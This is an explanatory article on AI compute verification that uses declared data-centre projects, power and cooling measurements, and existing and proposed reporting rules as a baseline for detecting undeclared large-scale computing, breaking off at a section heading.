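# Declared computing projects as a baseline for detecting illicit large-scale compute use

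## What a declared baseline is, and the traces that large-scale computing leaves

A declared baseline is the pattern of electricity use, heat, chips and workloads that an inspector should find if declarations about computing projects are true and complete. Developers, data-centre operators or states make these declarations to an authority. The inspector subtracts the baseline from what instruments and records show, and the remainder, called the residual, is what still needs explaining. The idea is part of AI verification, a young field that studies how governments or international bodies could check whether others follow agreed rules on advanced AI. The field borrows much of its structure from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have compared declarations with measurements for decades.

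Suppose an analyst at an inspectorate learns from grid records that one building draws 130 megawatts (MW). The analyst can infer little from that figure alone about what the building is used for. A cryptocurrency mine, an ordinary cloud data centre or a small aluminium smelter can draw that much. That is also roughly the power that 100,000 Nvidia H100s need. The H100 is an AI chip from 2022 that analysts now use as a unit of measure, and a cluster of 100,000 can train a very large model.

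Now suppose the operator has declared that the site uses 90,000 H100s to train AI models, and that cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent to the computers' power use. The analyst can calculate that such a site should draw about 119 MW, and can then ask the operator specifically about the 11 MW that the declaration doesn't explain.

### From chips to megawatts

AI chips are processors that do many multiplications in parallel. A cluster is a set of these chips that one organisation controls and can use together, usually over a fast network. Developers use clusters for training, in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on data, and for inference, or running the finished model to answer requests.

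A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training runs are measured in total FLOP and clusters in FLOP per second. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips of different makes and ages need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, in which a chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two. Newer chips also do more operations per watt, so 130 MW can run more than 100,000 H100-equivalents of them. A declaration that omits the chip type is therefore of limited use for predicting power use.

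Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Its share of the server's other processors, memory, fans and network switches brings that to something like 1.1 kilowatts (kW). The building needs power for cooling and electrical losses too, and the standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, each H100 costs the site about 1.3 kW. The subtraction is then:

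expected power = number of chips × power per chip, with its share of the server and network × PUE

residual = observed power − expected power

The declared building should draw about 119 MW (90,000 × 1.1 kW × 1.2). The residual of 11 MW would run about 8,500 more H100s. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, call a cluster large-scale once it has the power of thousands of high-end AI chips. But hot weather could also explain the residual. If the PUE of 1.2 was a yearly average and a hot afternoon raised it to 1.31, the 90,000 declared chips alone would draw 130 MW. All of these are round numbers, and an error in any of them changes the residual.

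### What an inspector can measure

A signature is any measurable trace of computing. Electricity use is the obvious one. Heat is another, because nearly all the power that enters a data centre leaves as heat. The building in the example has to shed about 130 MW through chillers, cooling towers or fans, most of which stand outdoors or on the roof. The site also needs a substation and usually rows of backup generators. The chips exchange data over cables that a monitoring device could tap. Purchase and shipping records document the chips' path from factory to rack, and a large project employs many people, some of whom may disclose what they know.

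The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes the general case for basing verification on computing hardware. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, and the amount roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Hardware takes up space and inspectors can count it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

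Power is the easiest of these traces to observe from outside, but it is also one of the most ambiguous. Baker and colleagues would account for chips instead, because electricity has so many other uses. To locate AI hardware, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would likewise follow chips through the supply chain rather than count on spotting secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. They also think inspectors would find it difficult to distinguish kinds of workload by power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead them, though temporary access to the code would help.

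These objections limit the uses of a power reading, but the subtraction still works. An analyst who knows the chip type can use the reading to calculate the maximum number of chips that could be running at full load, which is enough for many purposes. It is harder to determine from the reading what the chips were doing.

### Illicit under which rule?

Computing is illicit only if it breaks a rule, so a residual alone does not establish a violation. The 130 MW building could be lawful under one rule and in breach of another.

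The simplest kind of rule requires owners to declare any cluster or facility above a certain size, the registration threshold. An owner who fails to report one breaches the rule even if the facility is doing harmless work. Other rules apply to training runs: a government might require a licence or a notification before a run starts, or a treaty might cap the total FLOP. The UN board describes a version in which the developer notifies its government or an international body, and the company renting out the chips checks that notification before granting access. An unlicensed run on a registered cluster can draw as much power as a licensed one, so this kind of breach may leave no residual in the power data.

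Export controls apply to the chips themselves. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported further American curbs in November 2026. A chip is diverted if it ends up with a user or in a place that the rule forbids, whatever it computes there. Rules can also cover models, data and code. Baker and colleagues' examples include mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, a halt to work on a model that poses unmanageable risks, and limits on models specialised for military use.

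Even where a rule exists, an unexplained 11 MW should first prompt questions. For ambiguous findings, the same authors suggest starting with a request for clarification, then escalating to focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

Between states, most of these rules are still proposals, although the subject became part of ordinary diplomacy in 2026. In July employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were unsure that pacing would be worth its costs, but they recommended faster work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements. In September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz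 (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also discussed an emergency mechanism for AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, VOA reported, citing Reuters, in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). As of early December 2026, no AI treaty that requires states to declare their computing appears to be in force. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay reprinted in Greek, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development.

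### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. An incorrect declaration contains a false statement. For example, an operator might state that its chips spent the month answering customers' requests when they actually trained a new model. An incomplete declaration omits something the operator had to declare. For example, the operator might describe one building accurately but never mention a second.

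Nuclear safeguards make the same distinction. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check a state's account of its declared material by measuring and sampling it at known sites. Finding out whether the state has other material elsewhere is a separate problem. After 1991, Iraq's undeclared programme showed how badly an inspectorate could fail if it checked only declared material.

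Correctness and completeness need different evidence. An inspector can test correctness at a declared site by counting the chips, reading the meter or having part of the declared work run again, and one clear contradiction is enough to show that the claim is false. Completeness is the claim that nothing else exists in the territory, which no number of visits to declared sites can establish. The evidence for it has to come from outside the declaration, from grid data, satellite images, whistleblowers or a chip balance. A chip balance subtracts the chips retired and the chips declared from those that factories have produced, which leaves the number unaccounted for. This is why, in practice, self-reporting does not replace external oversight, as the UN board remarked.

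A residual does not always show which failure caused it. The extra 11 MW might come from a wrong chip count or from an undeclared cluster on another floor.

A false declaration can also make the residual disappear. Suppose the operator has 98,500 H100s and uses 8,500 of them for prohibited training. If it declares that all 98,500 are busy with permitted work, the expected power rises to 130 MW and the residual is zero. The permitted work is then a cover activity, which is genuine or pretended legitimate work used to explain away the signature of something prohibited. This declaration is worse than none, because an analyst without it would at least have kept the building on her list.

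### The four tasks of verification

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to AI. They would require organisations with large amounts of computing power to declare which clusters they own and how they use them. Declarations of use are far more sensitive, because they would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data and training code. Baker and colleagues therefore want technology that lets a verifier test this material without being able to copy it. Ownership is easier to disclose, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The power subtraction for the 130 MW building mostly requires facts about ownership, plus some information about how heavily the chips were used.

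The paper then divides verification into four tasks. All large-scale use complies with the rules if declared uses comply and no undeclared uses exist, and verifying each of these two conditions takes two tasks.

| Task | What it guards against | What a baseline contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.A: declared uses are accurate | An operator reports inference and trains a model | Some help: measurements can contradict a claimed use but rarely confirm it |
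| 1.B: declared uses have the required properties | A developer openly deploys a model without a required approval | Nothing directly: someone has to examine the model, data or code |
| 2.A: declared clusters have no undeclared uses | A registered cluster runs a secret job beside its declared ones | Its main use: declared jobs should add up to what the cluster could have done |
| 2.B: no undeclared clusters exist | Chips sit in an unreported part of a known data centre, or at a separate site | Indirect help: it exposes excess power at known sites and takes explained sites off the search list |

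Subtraction works most naturally in Task 2.A, where it is called compute accounting. In Scher and Thiergart's version, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the entries, partly by rerunning samples of the work (a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023). The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. In a 30-day month, 90,000 chips have 64.8 million chip-hours. If the verified jobs cover 60 million, the other 4.8 million equal about 6,700 chips running all month. Idle time and repairs may explain the difference, but the operator has to show that they do.

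How much the baseline helps with task 2.B depends on where the hidden cluster is. Extra chips inside a declared building raise its power draw, so an analyst can detect them from the residual. A standalone site has no declaration to compare with, so the baseline can only shorten the list of buildings an analyst has to consider. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as supplements, less robust than their main proposed methods, which are security features on chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They add that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved.

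A regime is about as strong as its weakest task, since a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. It may also split the work between unaccounted chip-hours in a declared cluster and an undeclared site, so that each portion is too small to stand out. The proposed remedy is a buffer, for example setting the threshold for each task at half the overall limit. If the limit were 10,000 H100s, the analyst would then have to notice 5,000, which draw 6.6 MW. For the 130 MW building, her estimate of expected power would need to be right to within about 5 per cent.

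## What existing and proposed rules require to be declared, and how complete the answers are

An analyst who needs to predict a building's power use to within 5 per cent must get most of her inputs from the operator. Governments already collect some of this information. AI laws require developers to report on models that took very large training runs, and data-centre operators must report their electricity use to energy registers. The two kinds of rule developed separately, and the reports go to different offices.

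### The fields a baseline needs

A declaration can serve as a baseline only if each of its fields predicts something that an inspector can look for elsewhere.

| Field | Use in the baseline | Independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Ties the other fields to one building | Satellite images, building permits, grid connection |
| Owner and operator | Identifies who has to answer questions | Company registers, electricity contracts |
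| Chip types and counts | Gives the expected power and the computing available | Sellers' shipping records, a count on site |
| Power capacity | Limits how many chips could run | Substation, generators and cooling equipment |
| Metered energy | Gives the average load over a period | The utility's own meter, waste heat |
| Users | Identifies whose work filled the chip-hours | Cloud billing records, network traffic |
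| Planned runs | Predicts when the chips will be busy, and with what | Power draw on the declared dates, traffic between chips, reruns of sample work |
| Dates of opening and upgrades | Explains sudden steps in the power record | Dated images, first draw from the grid |

The evidence in the last column is useful only if it comes from someone other than the declarer. For example, comparing an operator's energy figure with the operator's own meter mostly checks for arithmetic errors. The utility's readings are better evidence because the utility has a separate meter and a commercial reason to read it correctly.

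Undeclared computing is also easier to detect when energy use is reported more often. Suppose the 8,500 undeclared H100s in the 130 MW building train for 90 days and then stop. They use about 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh), while the 90,000 declared chips use about 1,040 GWh over the year. Monthly readings would show an excess of more than 9 per cent for three months, but a yearly total would show an excess of only 2.3 per cent, which a warm summer could explain.

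### Rules that start from the model

The United States had a rule that covered both training runs and clusters, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies had to report to the federal government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. They had to describe the training, the protection of the model weights and the results of safety tests.

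Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second within one data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order didn't specify the arithmetic precision, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold is ambiguous. At the H100's 16-bit rate it is 100,000, and the building with 90,000 declared H100s would have fallen just short. At its 8-bit rate, which is about twice as fast, the threshold is 50,000.

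In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these duties quarterly. Companies would have notified the department of any activity above the thresholds that was under way or planned within six months, then answered its follow-up questions. The proposal would also have raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce had not finalized the rule when the order lapsed.

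The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it. This duty has applied since August 2025, and requires notification once per model rather than every quarter. Developers must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including the computation used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The required items do not include the name of the data centre.

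California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the office a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same training threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires developers to declare their chips, clusters or electricity use.

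Converting these thresholds into chips and power makes them comparable with the thresholds for buildings. At 40 per cent of peak performance, about 3,200 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and draw 4.2 MW, including overheads. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes about 32,000 chips and 42 MW.

China's filing duties also apply to software, but they depend on its public use rather than the size of the training run. Since 2022, a provider whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion has had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI added a security assessment for public generative AI services that could have the same influence. Buildings come under a different authority, the National Development and Reform Commission. Its 2023 measures require an energy review for new projects that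 would use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year (about 570 kW of continuous power), including data centres, regardless of what they compute.

### The European register of buildings

The EU's register of data centres comes from a 2023 revision of its Energy Efficiency Directive (EED). Any data centre with at least 500 kW of installed power for its computing equipment has to report. That is enough to power about 450 H100s, so the threshold is low by the standards of AI law. Operators report by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year, through a national scheme or directly to a European database.

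Data centre operators report each site's name, location, owner, operator and opening date. They also report its floor area, installed computing power, total energy use, the energy use of the computing equipment, water, waste heat, data traffic, and the capacity of servers and storage. Operators can keep trade secrets from the public, but according to the Green Web Foundation, they must still submit the data to the European Commission through their member state. Data centres that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt from the publication duty.

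An analyst could calculate the site's PUE from the two energy figures, rather than estimating it from the climate and the cooling equipment. She could also use the installed power to set an upper limit on the number of chips.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by consultants, examines the first round of reporting, which covered 2023. By 20 June 2025 the consultants had data from 770 data centres, or 35 per cent of the estimated 2,199 in the EU. Coverage varied widely between countries. The data covered 335 of an estimated 456 data centres in Germany, 133 of 264 in France, 18 of 123 in Ireland and 7 of 103 in Sweden. Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no usable entries. Estonia had reported on three data centres, but the consultants excluded them because it gave ranges rather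 than absolute numbers.

The 35 per cent can't be read as a compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 sites rests largely on a commercial directory in which listing is voluntary, and it includes some sites too small to have a duty to report. Of the 770 that did report, only 608 were above 500 kW. The true rate could be higher or lower. According to the same assessment, no member state could supply full information on how many data centres operated within its borders. That matters more for detection than the percentage, because an authority without an independent list can't tell which declarations are missing.

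The largest sites are the relevant ones for AI, and the register contained few. Only 55 of the reporting data centres disclosed more than 10 MW of installed power, roughly enough for 9,000 H100s.

Problems with the first round of reporting explain part of the gap. Dietrich (2024) pointed out in *EED reporting limps out of the gate* that in September 2024, days before the first deadline, member states had not yet set up a way to give operators the reference IDs they needed to enter data. Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, and Ireland struggled to build a collection system. The first-round rules also let operators leave out energy and water figures if they gave a reason.

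### Errors in the entries

Operators who reported filled in most of the basic fields. About 97 per cent gave a valid total for energy and 94 per cent gave installed computing power. The consultants' plausibility checks found a physically impossible PUE below 1, the easiest kind of error to catch, in 0.9 per cent of 757 entries (about seven). In these entries, the reported energy use of the computing equipment exceeded that of the entire site.

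Other errors were far more common. The consultants flagged 183 sites for their full-load hours, the time a site would have to run at full capacity to use the energy it reported. The flagged values were typically below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. The consultants also flagged 94 sites for their PUE, often because it was missing or unrealistically high. Across all the checks, they rated 76.8 per cent of the reporting sites as reliable.

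The averages are also odd. Sites had a mean of 17.1 MW of installed computing power, but their mean energy use was equivalent to a constant draw of only 2.3 MW. The medians, 1.3 MW and 0.9 MW, are much more consistent with each other. A few operators entering watts instead of kilowatts could produce this pattern, and the European Commission report lists confusion over units among the likely causes of its outliers.

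Some reported values look wrong but are correct. A site that opened in autumn may have cooled its halls and charged its batteries for months before most of the servers arrived, so its PUE for that year will look implausibly high. The consultants could recognise such cases by comparing fields, which is one reason to ask for the opening date.

This is far from 5 per cent accuracy, but the errors seem to come mostly from carelessness and inexperience, and software can catch many of them on entry. The consultants were preparing a check that warns operators as they type. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which took part in the assessment, expected participation and quality to improve in later rounds. However, concerns about confidentiality compromised the second round, which covered 2024, according to Uptime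 Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). The Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state, which exposed persistent problems with quality.

### Why colocation leaves gaps

In a colocation data centre, one firm provides the space, power and cooling, and its customers install their own servers. Colocation sites made up 54 per cent of the data centres that reported in the first EU round.

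Suppose the 130 MW building is a colocation site with four tenants. The landlord knows the total power, the cooling load and probably how much electricity it supplies to each tenant, but may not know whether a tenant's racks contain H100s or other chips. The tenants know their own chips but not the site's PUE or what the other three are doing. If the law requires the landlord to report, the landlord can fill in the electricity fields but has to guess at the server fields or leave them blank. The EU rules allowed for this by letting colocation operators estimate server and storage capacity for the first two reporting rounds.

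Contracts make the problem worse. The European Commission report describes service agreements and confidentiality clauses that stop landlords from passing on customers' data without consent. Some operators lack consolidated figures for the whole facility. According to Hinterholzer, the gaps mainly affect data on the computing equipment, while electricity and water figures are easier to get.

This is the opposite of what a baseline needs from the landlord. A utility could supply the electricity figure without the landlord's help, but the chip count is much harder to get from outside the data centre.

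An AI developer may rent chips by the hour from a cloud company, which rents a data center hall from a landlord. The landlord knows the power, the cloud company knows the chips, and only the developer knows for certain what the training run was. A complete declaration therefore requires reports from all three and some way to match them.

### American energy surveys

The United States has no equivalent of the European register yet. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed a yearly survey of data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, enough for about 900 H100s. It expects about 1,400 sites to file, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments close on 26 January 2027. The first survey would take place in 2027 and collect data for 2026.

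The notice did not list the questions or specify whether answers would be compulsory. In April, however, the EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it planned a mandatory survey after a series of voluntary pilots. The pilot questions, which may indicate the final survey's content, covered yearly electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, PUE, cooling and some server metrics. Asking about on-site generation helps analysts because grid records alone understate the load of a site that runs its own gas turbines.

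The agency has reason to proceed slowly. In 2024 it halted an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners after two mining companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

The definition of a data centre affects how complete the answers are. The EIA's definition covers dedicated buildings and "delineated portions" of buildings, so a server hall inside an office block would count. The new survey would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), which relied on the legal news service JD Supra.

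The article describes two further measures under which utilities would do the reporting. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities to enter customers with loads of 50 MW or more in a large-load registry. A bill that Congress reportedly passed on 1 December would have the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of the electricity industry. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, these measures could be more useful for verification than the operators' survey, because the utility has its own meter and usually no stake in what its customer computes.

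Two bills in Congress would create a third channel. Representative Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9183 with Nanette Barragán in June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version, S. 4727, a day later. The House bill covers any facility or connected group of facilities above 50 MW that houses infrastructure for AI training, inference or deployment. The operator would report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency on the "full range of environmental impacts", and the agency would publish everything except confidential commercial information.

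Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) compares the two current bills with a 2024 bill that would have let companies choose whether to report. An operator that ignored the new duty would get a request to correct its failure, and the agency could fine it once the report was six months late. The House bill doesn't set the amount of the fine or provide extra money to run the scheme. Both current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

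### Thresholds in the treaty proposals

Drafters of possible treaties have proposed much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the proposals, all from 2025, contain numerical thresholds: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The last column of the table below applies the earlier figure of 1.3 kW per H100 to the lower cluster threshold.

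| Proposal | Training run: monitoring or licence above | Training run: ban above | Cluster: monitoring or licence above | Cluster: ban above | Power at the lower cluster threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | None | 21 kW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP per second | 130 kW |
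| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP per second | 1.3 MW |

The building with 90,000 H100s would need a licence under Aguirre's scheme and would be illegal under that of Miotti and colleagues.

The threshold of 16 H100s is far lower than the others because it goes with strict limits on training. A cluster that size draws less than half as much power as a 50 kW car charger. Running at 40 per cent of peak, it would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues want monitoring to start, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where they want a ban. But they would also prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training (further training of an already capable model), and 16 H100s could do that much in six months.

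A lower threshold also means many more declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim (2023) of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A register that started at 21 kW would have to include server rooms at universities and small firms, which nobody has counted. The right threshold also falls over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

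Seven of the eight treaty proposals include a registry of chip locations. Five of those seven also include reports on how owners use their computing power. These five would combine two kinds of declaration that existing law keeps separate.

### Models in one register, buildings in another

The table below sorts the main American and European rules by what they require to be declared. It gives thresholds in H100s, using the same assumptions as before.

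| Rule | Smallest case covered | Site and owner | Chips | Electricity | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 100,000 H100s in one data centre, or 32,000 for 90 days | Yes | Total computing power | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 3,200 H100s for 90 days | No | No | Estimate for each model | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 32,000 H100s for 90 days | No | No | No | Only through reports about models |
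| EU data-centre database | 450 H100s | Yes | Server capacity | Yearly | No |
| EIA survey (proposed) | 900 H100s | Yes | Perhaps, as server metrics | Yearly | No |
| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 (pending) | 38,000 H100s | Yes | No | Probably, as an environmental impact | No |

None of the rules in force connects a declared model to a declared building. Executive Order 14110 came closest, because a company that trained a large model in its own large cluster would have reported both to the same government. The two pending bills single out buildings that do AI work, but the reports would describe the buildings' environmental effects, not their training runs.

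A more basic problem for detection is that the energy registers record a site's electricity use but not its chips, so an analyst can't calculate the expected power. The closest field in the EU database is server capacity, which the European Commission report acknowledged may have been too vague to capture servers built around GPUs such as the H100. If the operator of the 130 MW building adds 8,500 secret chips and reports the higher electricity use, its entry will match the utility's meter and there will be no residual.

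This is not surprising, given the registers' purpose. In the recitals to the EU's reporting rules, the European Commission gives that purpose as planning and assessing sustainability, and a planner needs neither chip counts nor monthly figures. The data also arrive late. Energy that a European site used in January 2026 need not appear in the database until May 2027.

Legal limits on how the answers can be used may be harder to change than the list of fields on the form. The EIA would publish its results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law restricts the answers to statistical purposes, so an inspector could not use a single site's return as evidence against its operator. Confidentiality encourages honest answers, and the European experience suggests that operators care about it. A register for verification would need different rules, which give a small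 inspectorate access and keep the answers secret from everyone else.

In Europe, at least, linking a declared training run to a data centre would be a small technical step. The EU system already relies on a reference ID for each data centre, and the AI Act already requires developers to document training computation and energy. The Act's documentation list does not require the data centre's ID or the dates of the run. An authority that knew both could look for the run's energy use at that site, which would be about 92 GWh for a run of 10^26 FLOP on the earlier assumptions.

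## Predicting a declared facility's power use and comparing it with observation

None of the registers in force collects enough to predict a site's power use, so suppose an operator fills in a better form. It declares 100,000 H100s in one building, along with the server model, the average load and the PUE. An analyst can then add a factor for utilisation to the earlier formula:

expected site power = number of chips × server power per chip × utilisation × PUE

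She takes the number of chips from the declaration. To estimate server power per chip, she divides the manufacturer's maximum power for a whole server by the number of chips in it, then adds a share of the power for the other computing equipment in the building. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. *Methodology*, the guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres, adds 14 per cent for the other equipment, which brings the figure to 1.45 kW.

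Utilisation here means average power draw as a fraction of that maximum, whereas the 40 per cent in earlier calculations was a fraction of peak arithmetic speed. A chip can spend much of its time waiting for data and still draw most of its rated power. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured one H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a language model (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024). It drew at most about 8.4 kW, 18 per cent below its rating, even with the chips almost fully busy. On that evidence, utilisation won't often exceed 0.82, and pauses and repairs lower the average further. At 0.75, each chip accounts for 1.1 kW, as in the earlier examples, and the site's computing equipment draws 109 MW.

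PUE varies a lot between operators. Epoch AI cites an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025 and an Uptime Institute average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. Its own defaults are 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. These are peak values, slightly above the yearly average. Depending on where the PUE falls between 1.09 and 1.44, the same 109 MW of equipment would need anything from 119 to 157 MW at the site's meter. With a declared PUE of 1.2, the prediction is:

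100,000 × 1.45 kW × 0.75 × 1.2 ≈ 130 MW

### How wrong the prediction can be

Many published estimates skip the utilisation factor and multiply the manufacturer's rating by the hours of use. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) compared that shortcut with measurements of H100 servers during training and found errors of 27 to 37 per cent. The paper's own statistical model, fitted to measured power, had an average error of 11.5 per cent. For the 130 MW site, the shortcut would be off by 35 to 48 MW and the model by about 15 MW. The tests covered individual servers. Some of the errors should cancel across a building that runs thousands of unrelated jobs, but they won't if the whole building is working on a single training run, which is the case an inspector cares about most.

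Declared FLOP are a worse basis for predicting energy use than declared chip-hours. Latif and colleagues cut the energy needed to train their image classifier to a quarter by raising the batch size (the number of images the program processes at once) from 512 to 4,096. An authority looking for a declared run of 10^26 FLOP in a site's energy record would therefore need to know how efficiently the developer ran it, because the figure of 92 GWh holds only if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

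If a declaration gives 100,000 H100-equivalents but not the chip type, the predicted power use could vary by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a database entry updated in September 2026, lists an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment at the site, or 1.2 kW each. Epoch projects that in 2028, after Google adds newer chips, the site will have 904,000 on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each. With the 2028 mix of chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw only 52 MW at a PUE of 1.2.

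Each unexplained megawatt is also a greater concern with newer chips, because it can power more computing. If the prediction for the 130 MW site is accurate to within 10 per cent, a further 13 MW could go unnoticed. That is enough to power about 10,000 more H100s or, at the efficiency projected for Omaha, chips equivalent to 25,000 H100s.

### Measuring a site from outside

The best measurements come from the utility's billing meter, which is normally accurate to within 1 per cent and records what the site drew, but not any power the operator generates itself. Most other outside evidence concerns capacity, the most the site could draw, and an operator may run a site well below its capacity for years.

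A substation limits how much power a site can draw from the grid. In the United States, data centres normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Designers often size the generators to carry the whole site at peak demand. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites, so an estimate of a site's size based on its generators may be too low.

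The cooling equipment is harder to leave out, and most of it stands where a satellite can see it. Epoch AI buys satellite images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, sharp enough to count the fans on each unit. It then estimates the unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships that it found in the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas turn the result into power:

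power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = power of computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is there because power supplies and lighting also give off heat that the units have to remove.

Images of one of Google's Omaha buildings show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model converts these to 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by a standard conversion.

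Agreement is not usually this close. According to Epoch AI, product specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be as much as twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. The model was nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch obtained the true capacity, and its other estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as one calculated from the number of chips. But the errors were larger at first, and Epoch then tuned the model partly on those same reference values, so the range probably understates the model's error. Epoch separately estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is a better guide to the likely error at a new site.

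These figures assume that the analyst has correctly identified the cooling equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), too much for a building of that size, because the units were air-cooled condensers. The model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

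Combining several kinds of evidence gives a better estimate than relying on one. For the buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six sources, including reported capacities and its own cooling and chip models. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most consistent value. The highest estimate was still 29 per cent above that figure.

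### Heat shows whether the site is running

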